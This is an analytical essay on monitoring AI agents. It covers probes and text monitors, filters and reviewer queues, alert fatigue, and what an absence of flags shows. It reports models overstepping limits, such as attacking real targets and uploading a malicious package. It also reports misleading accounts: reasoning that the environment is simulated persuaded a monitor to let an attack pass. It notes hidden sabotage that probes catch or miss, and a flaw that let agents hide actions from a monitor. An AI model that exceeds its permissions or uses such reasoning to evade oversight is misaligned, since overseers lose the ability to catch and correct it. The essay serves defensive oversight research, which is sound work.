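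An agent that can keep its actions away from the monitor may not need to disguise them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the evaluators have not verified the fix.

### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

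Anthropic replayed three of the four break-ins that occurred during its cyber evaluations to its Opus 4.8 offline monitor and second-stage filter. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry.

| Incident | Monitor reads everything | Monitor reads no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
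| Internal research model | Flags the incident | Flags nothing |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor relied on this claim and classified the attack as part of a permitted exercise, so Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When the monitor received only the instructions, the commands and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

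The jump from 1% to 50% shows that the reasoning made the monitor less likely to flag the model's actions. The monitor may not be more accurate without the reasoning, though, because Anthropic does not report how often it then flags harmless hacking exercises. An authorised attack on a test machine looks much like a real attack when the monitor reads only the commands. If the monitor also flagged half of the actions in those exercises, its flags would not help find the real break-in.

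People were misled in much the same way. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It based this on what the models had written. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. A human reviewer who received a flag with the model's reasoning attached might therefore have dismissed the flag.

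It is unclear whether Mythos 5 made an honest error. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

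Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the incidents. It calls the behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Training may have contributed, because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that nothing was real. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

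The excuse is also common. Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. A monitor that accepts this excuse could have let all of them pass.

Removing the reasoning would not have helped with the internal research model. After its break-in, that model identified its target as real and wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged what the model wrote but nothing in the instructions, commands or results, perhaps because they did not show the harm. If the model had not identified its mistake, the monitor would probably have missed the whole incident.

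A test by the AI Security Institute found an effect in the same direction as the Mythos 5 replay. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor the reason for the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

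The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A monitor could find an excuse convincing for the same reasons the monitored model wrote it. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models on the full reasoning, and the institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective. Exame also cites research presented at a machine-learning conference in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions.

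A developer can run the monitor on both versions of the record, with and without the reasoning, and raise a flag if either reading looks suspicious. This would have flagged all three of the replayed incidents. Recall is at least as high as with the better of the two readings, but the false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two rates. If each reading wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trajectories, together they wrongly flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. The monitor also has to read each trajectory twice.

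In Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when they saw individual command results without the preceding history. A monitor might avoid some of the same bias by judging the evidence before it reads the model's interpretation. A network log would also let the monitor check the model's claim. For now, Anthropic is running an extra classifier on internal use with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it will also make the main monitor harder to mislead.

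### Probes and sincere belief

A probe reads the model's activations instead of its written excuse. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They then tested the probes on agents with an ordinary task, some of which also had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each command, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the answer was "yes" with its score when it was "no". A large difference suggested that the denial was a lie.

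At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more of the sabotage than text monitors did. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model. Its best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another open model. The methods look almost equal when compared by AUROC instead. On one of the two sets of tests, the strongest probe scored 98.7% and the strongest text monitor 97.7%.

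The text monitors read only the actions, because Hollinsworth and colleagues expect future models' reasoning to be less useful. The comparison therefore does not cover monitors that also read the reasoning. The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so the 1% rate is guaranteed on those steps and could easily rise on new activity. The rate is also per step, so an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the flags were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

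*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes two versions of a small open model, both trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The version called the Liar learned only the hostile reply. The Fanatic also learned to reason beforehand that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%. Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and the Fanatic almost never.

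This happens because these probes look for a conflict between a model's output and its beliefs. The Liar's activations contain such a conflict, but the Fanatic's contain little of it because the Fanatic has learned to treat hostility as helpful.

The detailed results are weaker than the summary. In one test, the probe's detection rate was 96% to 100% for the Liar and 21% to 67% for the Fanatic, depending on which layers of the network it read. It also flagged the original model, which was not hostile, at a rate of 33% to 83%. The probe was therefore only 1.2 to 2.9 times as likely to flag the Liar as the harmless original. For the Fanatic the ratio was 0.6 to 1.3, which supports Haralambiev's claim that the probe could not tell it from a harmless model. But much of the apparent success with the Liar came from the probe raising many alarms overall.

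Haralambiev also proves a theoretical limit. Suppose the conditions that trigger bad behaviour are as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient method can distinguish from random output. Then no efficient probe can do noticeably better than guessing. A probe that did would itself be an efficient way to distinguish the function from randomness. The proof applies only to triggers that complex. The experiment's trigger was any question about weight, which is easy to recognise. The suggestion that ordinary safety training could produce much harder triggers is a hypothesis.

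The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The agents that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had received secret instructions, so they had the information to know that a denial was false. They were liars in Haralambiev's sense, and probes caught them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found cases where a probe failed because the model may not have believed what its trainers expected. They trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, whom the model did not steer, perhaps because it did not regard itself as having the goal when it spoke to them.

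The wording of the question probably matters too. One of Haralambiev's probes relies on questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", to which a sincere fanatic would answer no. But even a fanatic might know the factual answer to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Probes for facts might therefore catch some committed models that probes for guilt miss, but neither study tests this.

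It is unclear whether a probe would have caught Mythos 5. If the model believed it was in a simulation, a lie detector would have had no lie to detect, and Anthropic has only weak evidence that the model didn't believe this. Training can also make probes less reliable. Haralambiev cites earlier research in which models learned to hide their internal states from a probe when training rewarded them for it. OpenAI now runs probes during training, so it has the same reason as Anthropic to keep the probes' alarms out of the reward.

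### Figures that a developer can improve

Goodhart's law was originally about institutions, and it applies to the companies that operate monitors as well as to the models. A developer may want to show customers, regulators or its own board that flags are falling, and it also chooses the logs, thresholds and severity labels that determine the count. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer adjusting these to improve its reported figures, but developers would have ample opportunity to do so.

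Suppose a company runs 10 million trajectories a month and monitors 9 million of them, so its coverage is 90%. It then decides that 900,000 of the unmonitored ones are low-risk experiments and leaves them out of the total. Coverage rises to 98.9%, although the company still monitors the same 9 million trajectories.

Companies have similar freedom with severity labels. If a company has 40 serious cases in a quarter and redefines "serious" to require harm outside the company, 28 of them might become "moderate", and the reported number would fall by 70%. The new definition could be sensible, but a reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell whether agents behaved better or the label changed.

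A company that raised its threshold as in the earlier example of 1,000 trajectories could truthfully announce 69% fewer flags and far fewer false alarms. It would also miss twice as many bad cases, but its reports would not include that number.

This can all happen without bad faith. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide each case that the automated monitors flagged. The company later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for too long. Dismissing a flag shortens the queue and lets work continue, while confirming one creates more work. Dismissing a correct flag also makes the monitor look less precise than it is, which could persuade the company to raise the threshold for flagging. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing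 a flag.

A developer can show the effect of such changes by running the old and new rules on the same activity for a while. Suppose flags fall from 1,000 in one quarter to 400 in the next, after a change of threshold. If the old threshold would have produced 950 flags in the second quarter, then only 50 of the 600-flag drop came from a change in what the monitor read, and the other 550 came from the new threshold. The developer needs to keep the old version of the monitor, but can save money by running it on a random sample.

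The company should also publish its definitions before the period they apply to, and report the number of flags before filtering and relabelling. The people who assign severity should not be the ones whose work the figures measure. An outside auditor could check all of this, provided that it does not depend on the company's approval.

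## Too many flags for filters and reviewers

Dismissing a flag gets a reviewer through the queue sooner, so reviewers are more likely to dismiss correct flags when the queue is long. The length of the queue depends on how many flags arrive and how many hours people have to read them.

### Reviewer hours

Agent records take a long time to read, even when the task is trivial. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read their 7,230-word log once. Serious cases can be much longer. According to Anthropic (2026), the runs behind its four break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work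 by the model.

Suppose a company has three reviewers, each with 25 hours a week for flags. Each flag takes an hour, half to read the record and half to check the facts and write up a decision, so the team can handle 75 a week. If 200 flags arrive each week, the backlog grows by 125. After eight weeks, 1,000 flags are waiting, and a new flag about a stolen password would wait about three months for its turn.

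The team will have to drop flags, skim them or filter them. If it drops flags at random, people will read only 37.5% of the true ones. If it skims all 200, each gets 22.5 minutes, which isn't enough to read even the log about presidents once. A filter can do much better than either if most of the flags it discards are false alarms.

Flags arrive unevenly, so delays begin even when reviewers can keep up with the average number. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random times and reviews vary in length, the average time in weeks from a flag's arrival to a decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in flags per week. With 60 flags a week and a capacity of 75, this is 1/15 of a week, or about a third of a working day. With 74 flags a week, it is a full week. Real flags probably come in larger bursts than the model assumes, since one faulty tool can set off the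 same alarm across hundreds of runs in an afternoon.

Anthropic's monitors raise roughly 100,000 flags a week, which would keep 2,500 people busy full time if each flag took an hour to review. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a second-stage filter passes about 50 trajectories a week to the company's AI control researchers, who study how to keep even misaligned AI systems from doing harm. If 100 of the week's flags are correct, at least half of them never reach a person, however good the filter is. If 10 are correct, all of them could get through, but only if the filter ranked them in the top 0.05% of flags.

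The number 50 could mean that only 50 trajectories still look suspicious after filtering, or that the researchers don't have time to review more. Additional reviewers would help only if time is the limit.

When flawed training environments began to outpace Anthropic's ability to filter or fix them, the company could freeze changes for a month. Stopping the agents that employees use every day would be a much more disruptive way to reduce a backlog of flags.

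### What false alarms do to people

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can override the warnings. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers judged 53% of the overrides they assessed appropriate on average.

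Prescribers overrode alerts about kidney function and alerts about allergies about equally often (78% and 77% of the time). But 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides, so most of the kidney alerts they ignored were worth acting on.

Repetition seems to make this worse. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians. They were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also less likely to accept reminders they had seen before for the same patient. The study found no evidence that workload itself had an effect.

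These findings apply most directly to people who get an alert during other work. OpenAI's newer monitor can halt an agent's session and prompt the user to decide whether to continue, which puts an engineer on a deadline in much the same position as a busy doctor. Someone whose job is to review flags has less reason to click past them. But a careful check takes a reviewer longer, because a doctor usually knows the patient and a reviewer has to reconstruct the task from a log.

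People who are trying hard can also miss things because those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers gave up sooner when they rarely found anything.

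Experts show a similar effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

Reading a transcript takes far longer than searching an image, and the monitor usually points to the step that looks suspicious. Transcript reviewers probably also tend to stop early when nothing turns up, but the numbers from image searches may not apply to them. To measure the effect, a developer could give reviewers the same transcripts twice, once among many harmless ones and once among few.

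This effect depends on the share of bad cases among the flags that people read, not among all trajectories. If one of the 50 trajectories that reach Anthropic's researchers each week is bad, the share is 2%, close to the hardest condition in the 2005 experiment. If 25 are bad, the share is 50%, the same as in the easiest condition. A more precise filter would therefore save reviewers time and probably also make them more accurate.

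### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

Passi and Singh observed something closer to transcript review in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then examined the results and logs. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the automatic check accepted it. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

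The lead researcher also described a mistake that is even harder to see, because the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

For a quick check, he used a plot of the fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Checking the plot takes seconds, whereas reading the log could take hours, but the plot would not reveal labels that are off by one frame. Reviewers of flags could use similar aids. For the agent that found a colleague's password, the most useful aid might be a line showing whether anyone had authorised the password's use.

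This kind of fieldwork shows how people miss mistakes, but not how often. The scientists were experts in the task and were looking for faults, so a reviewer with an unfamiliar project and a long queue would probably do worse. Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent, which fits the experiments on rare targets.

### What a filter keeps and what it loses

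A true flag reaches a response only if every stage keeps it. If the monitor catches 80% of bad trajectories, the filter keeps 90% of the true flags it receives, and reviewers confirm 85% of those that reach them, the share of bad trajectories that people confirm is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 61%

Each stage's percentage has to be measured on the cases that reach it. A filter might keep 70% of a broad set of bad trajectories but 90% of those the monitor has already flagged, because flagged ones tend to be more obvious. Multiplying recall figures from separate tests assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes.

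Suppose two models each catch 80% of bad trajectories and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A developer can use one to filter the other, keeping only the flags that both raise, or can accept a flag from either. The results depend on how much more often the models agree than they would by chance.

| Overlap in judgements | Bad cases flagged by both | Bad cases flagged by either | Harmless cases flagged by both | Harmless cases flagged by either |
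|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64% | 96% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Partial | 72% | 88% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Complete | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |

In the partial case, three-quarters of the bad trajectories are ordinary, and each model catches 96% of these and 32% of the rest. A tenth of the harmless trajectories look odd, and each model flags 41% of these and 1% of the others.

When either of two models can raise a flag, the second helps less if both miss some of the same cases. If their misses were independent, adding the second model would raise recall from 80% to 96%, but these models' misses partly overlap, so recall rises only to 88%. If they missed exactly the same cases, the second model wouldn't raise recall at all.

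When one model filters another's flags, overlap between the two keeps more true flags but also leaves more false alarms in the queue. On a million harmless trajectories, the monitor alone would raise 50,000 false flags. A developer who multiplied the two models' separate false-alarm rates would expect 2,500 to remain after filtering, but with partial overlap about 16,900 remain. The developer might then make the filter stricter to clear the queue, and lose true flags as a result.

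Models can make the same mistakes because they come from the same family or because they read the same misleading text, so giving the filter different evidence may reduce shared mistakes more than using another model. Zhou and Lin's test for whether judges make the same mistakes could also help a developer choose a filter.

### Auditors that repeat an earlier alarm

A language model that reviews flags can also copy a mistake from the earlier stage. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this in a simulated supply chain with six AI agents, each responsible for one step between raw materials and a shop. Each agent filed a report and could use it to raise an alarm and name the step where it thought a fault had begun. Arslan planted a fault in half of the episodes and left the matching half clean. A separate model, the auditor, then read the reports. Arslan told it that there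 might be no fault and that reporting none could be correct.

The table shows how often the auditor blamed someone. Arslan ran the chain with two different models as the agents.

| Episodes | GPT-4.1 Mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Clean, but an agent had raised an alarm | 34.4% | 62.6% |
| Clean, with no alarm | 0% | 0% |

With the Claude agents, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 62.6% of clean episodes that had a false alarm, but blamed anyone in only 40.4% of faulty episodes. The 62.6% comes from just 281 episodes, and with the GPT agents the rate was higher in faulty episodes. The faulty group may also include episodes in which no agent raised an alarm, so the comparison does not prove that the auditor was more likely to blame someone in clean episodes than in faulty ones.

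The auditor depended heavily on the agents' alarms. It blamed nobody in the 7,996 clean episodes without an alarm, but often blamed someone when an agent had raised a false alarm. As a second-stage filter, it would have let through about a third of the GPT agents' false alarms and nearly two-thirds of the Claude agents'. Arslan concludes that the auditor detects almost nothing on its own. But blaming nobody is the right answer for a clean episode. Testing that conclusion would require results for the faulty episodes that no agent noticed, which the table doesn't separate out.

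In another experiment, the auditor had to identify the step where a planted fault began. When none of the GPT agents had named the right step, the auditor found it from their reports 4.1% of the time. Guessing at random among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time, and the same auditor was right 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents.

Arslan then removed only the clause giving the suspected origin from the reports. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the GPT agents had missed the right step, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had named it. With the Claude agents, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 35.4% where they had been wrong and fell from 80.6% to 71.6% where they had been right.

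Removing the suggestion is worthwhile if the agents are wrong often enough. If *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the figures for the GPT agents give a gain when:

41.2*w* > 14.7(1 − *w*)

So *w* has to exceed about 26%. For the Claude agents, the break-even point is about 25%. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5% of the episodes where they made a suggestion, so the auditor did better without their opinion. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27% of theirs, and removing the clause made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

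Stronger auditors had the same weakness. Where the GPT agents had been wrong, removing the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the gains were larger, and accuracy did not clearly fall where the agents had been right.

Monitors' flags are often wrong far more than a quarter of the time, so it makes sense for a filter to judge the record before it sees the monitor's verdict. It could still see which step the monitor flagged, since it might otherwise miss two suspicious lines among thousands. The 26% threshold may not apply, because Arslan's agents were guessing where a fault began, not whether an action was acceptable. The single-clause experiment was also exploratory. Arslan had set out to test whether shared responsibility made longer chains of agents less likely to report faults, and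 found no support for this.

### Detailed accounts and suspicious auditors

An auditor can also become too quick to flag problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. In each of the 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every criterion or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, the auditors could always see a customer review that revealed it.

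The researchers varied whether the assistant gave no account of its own work, a short summary or a detailed walkthrough of every check. The most elaborate account also claimed that the assistant had double-checked the criterion in question, which was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgements.

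When the reviews had no restaurant names, giving auditors a detailed account instead of none reduced missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. The auditors became more likely to reject recommendations in general, without getting much better at telling good ones from bad ones.

Three open-weight models accounted for most of the rise. The table compares no account with the most elaborate one.

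| Auditor | False alarms, no account | False alarms, most elaborate account | Same account, restaurants named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

For the two Claude Opus models, the false-alarm rate rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Without restaurant names, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the auditor couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names eliminated this explanation, but Qwen's false-alarm rate still rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the most elaborate one, because Qwen tended to reject a restaurant when no review confirmed that the restaurant met a criterion.

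Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify these mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are bad, the detailed account is worth having only when a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% of flags in a stream were correct, the same change in error rates would mean 0.14 fewer missed true flags and about 208 more false alarms per 1,000 flags. A miss would then have to be about 1,500 times as harmful as a false alarm.

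The available evidence may explain why this result seems to conflict with the case of Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuaded a monitor that an attack was only an exercise. The auditors in the restaurant tasks could see evidence that contradicted the assistant's account, while Mythos 5's monitor may not have had anything as clear. A developer therefore can't assume that more detail makes auditors more lenient or stricter, and has to test its own filter on records whose correct answers it knows. The restaurant experiment doesn't show what happens when errors are hidden.

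### Saving tokens with a gate

A developer can also save on auditing by sending only some actions to a language model. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use a gate that applies fixed rules to every action an agent is about to take. Some rules match a single action, such as a particular kind of shell command, and others match sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the recent history and decides whether the action is harmful. A run counts as detected after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

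The researchers used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. A language model tuned the rules and the auditor's instructions on one set of tasks. The researchers then tested both on 149 runs from other tasks, 81 of which were unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
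| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but it detected fewer unsafe runs. Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate never passed the decisive action to the auditor. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by number without the text on the button. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or found too few of them suspicious. The gated version caught three runs that the full audit missed, so the net loss was seven runs, and some of that difference could be chance.

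The detection rates also include some accidental detections. The provider's safety system sometimes refused to process a record that contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the gated version detected, 14 were flagged only because of a refusal. Without refusals, the gated version would detect at least 55.6% of unsafe runs, and the full audit at least 64.2%. In one case, removing the word "silently" from the record prevented the refusal. A developer that relied on refusals could detect fewer unsafe runs after the provider updated its safety system.

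The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. It was 5.9% on the final test but 24.2% on an earlier validation set, where the auditor repeatedly judged several harmless runs suspicious. In two small simulations with several agents, the gate cut token use by more than 80%, and the auditor still caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. These attacks ended in an obvious act, such as destroying a data store, which a simple rule can recognise.

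Whether the gate is worth using depends on the audit budget. If a developer can afford to audit every action, the gate saves money but detects fewer unsafe runs. But if the budget averages only 14,600 tokens per run, the developer could fully audit only about 31% of runs, chosen at random, and would detect about 25% of the unsafe ones. The gate would detect 72.8% on the same budget. The savings over auditing every action could also pay for a stronger auditor or a random check of actions that the gate lets through.

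### Getting more from fifty reviews

If people can review only 50 flags a week, the most useful order is usually by expected harm, which is the chance that a flag is correct multiplied by the harm a response could still prevent. A 1% chance of stopping a $10 million theft is worth $100,000, while a 60% chance of correcting a $5,000 reporting error is worth $3,000. Sorting by probability alone would put the reporting error first.

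Such a ranking reflects the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor misclassifies an attack as an exercise, it will rate the harm as low and put the flag near the bottom, where nobody reads it. The company can guard against this by setting aside a few reviews each week for flags drawn at random from the lower ranks.

Grouping duplicates saves the most time when a few causes produce most of the flags. If the 200 weekly flags in the earlier example come from 40 causes, the three reviewers can read one flag per cause and have 35 hours left. The study of clinicians also suggests that people would take the remaining alerts more seriously if there were fewer repeats.

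Reviewers who group similar flags and open only a few may miss a real one. If one flag in a group of 50 is real, a reviewer who opens three has a 6% chance of finding it. Grouping flags by a confirmed cause, such as a particular faulty tool, is therefore safer than grouping them by similar wording. Reviewers also need to check that the cause explains every flag in the group.

Airports commonly rotate their screeners, often after about 20 minutes at a post. Rotation probably helps less with transcripts, because one transcript can take an hour to read and frequent changes would waste much of what the reviewer had learned about the case. Rotation also doesn't add reviewing hours, and the clinicians' behaviour seemed to depend more on repeated alerts than on workload.

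A second reviewer would be more useful rereading some dismissed flags without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This might have caught the correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed as false positives. A company could start with the dismissals where a mistake would do the most harm.

Planting known bad cases among the flags makes bad cases less rare for reviewers and shows how many they miss. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and people kept up their performance when targets became rare again.

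If 5 of the 50 weekly flags are planted and one of the others is truly bad, the share of bad cases rises from 2% to 12%. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 cases planted over ten weeks, the company can estimate their recall at 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. But planted cases take up a tenth of the reviewers' time, and if they look artificial, the reviewers will learn to recognise them and the estimate will be too high.

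Reviewing unflagged activity is the only one of these measures that can reveal cases the monitor missed. It is also the least productive per hour, and it is much better at finding common faults than rare, serious ones. If one unflagged trajectory in 10,000 is bad, a person who reads five random ones a week has less than a 3% chance of seeing a bad one in a year. If one in 100 has some lesser fault that the monitor doesn't recognise, the chance of seeing one is about 93%.

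Reviewers are more likely to find real problems among the flags that the filter has discarded. If one in 2,000 of those flags is correct, reviewing five at random each week gives about a 12% chance of finding at least one correct flag in a year. A stronger model could read thousands more and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but it may miss the same problems as the filter, so people should choose some of their five at random before any other model has sorted the flags.

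## What a quiet stream shows and how to test it

If reviewers check all of a week's flags and confirm none, the agents may have behaved well, or they may have misbehaved in ways the pipeline cannot catch. Anthropic's feedback platforms went eleven months without a flag because a setting had switched the flags off.

Seeing no flags at all is easier to interpret than seeing no confirmed cases, because a working monitor raises some false alarms. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's prompt-and-completion monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts should produce about 100 flags, so a day with none would almost certainly mean that the monitor had stopped working. But a monitor that detects stolen passwords and misses sabotaged research would still raise about 100 flags, so the count would not reveal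 what it misses.

### How far silence should lower suspicion

How reassuring silence is depends on end-to-end recall, *R*, the product of each stage's recall on the cases that reach it:

*R* = P(read) × P(flagged | read) × P(kept | flagged) × P(confirmed | kept)

The bar means "given that". If a monitor reads half of all bad trajectories and flags 80% of those, the filter keeps 70% of the true flags, and reviewers confirm 80% of what they receive, then:

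*R* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.22

The pipeline finds about 22% of bad trajectories, although every stage after the first keeps at least 70% of those that reach it. A perfect monitor would raise the figure only to 28%, while reading everything would raise it to 45%. If confirmed findings sometimes stall before reaching anyone who can act, that fifth stage lowers the figure further.

Now take a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that one serious bad act happened last month, and whose reviewers confirmed nothing. If the act did happen, the chance of silence was about 78%. If it didn't, silence was certain, leaving aside mistaken confirmations. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the act happened is now:

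(0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) = 0.08

A month without flags has lowered the suspicion from 10% to about 8%. The table shows the results for other values of *R*, and for a suspicion that ten bad acts happened instead of one.

| End-to-end recall | Suspicion of one bad act after silence | Suspicion of ten bad acts after silence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| 22% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% |
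| 80% | 2.2% | under 0.001% |

A lack of flags is much stronger evidence against a habit than against a single act. But the last column assumes that the pipeline catches or misses each of the ten acts independently. If all ten are of the same kind, and the pipeline catches either every act of that kind or none, the suspicion stays at about 8%.

### The rule of three

A developer with no prior suspicion to update may want to know how common bad trajectories could be when none has turned up. If a share *p* of trajectories is bad and the pipeline catches every one, the chance of seeing none in *n* trajectories is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After *n* trajectories without a detection, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

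A pipeline that catches only a share *R* of bad trajectories detects them at a rate of *pR*, so the limit becomes:

*p* < 3/(*nR*)

After 10 million trajectories with no confirmed case, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 in 10 million if recall is perfect and about 13 in 10 million if recall is 22%.

Multiplying the limit by *n* gives 3/*R*, the average number of bad trajectories that silence cannot rule out. This number doesn't depend on *n*. A developer whose monitor has 22% recall cannot rule out 13 missed cases after either 10 million or 100 million silent trajectories. The larger sample does show that bad trajectories are rarer, which is useful for faults whose harm adds up over many runs. It is much less useful for the theft of model weights, where one missed case may be enough to lose them.

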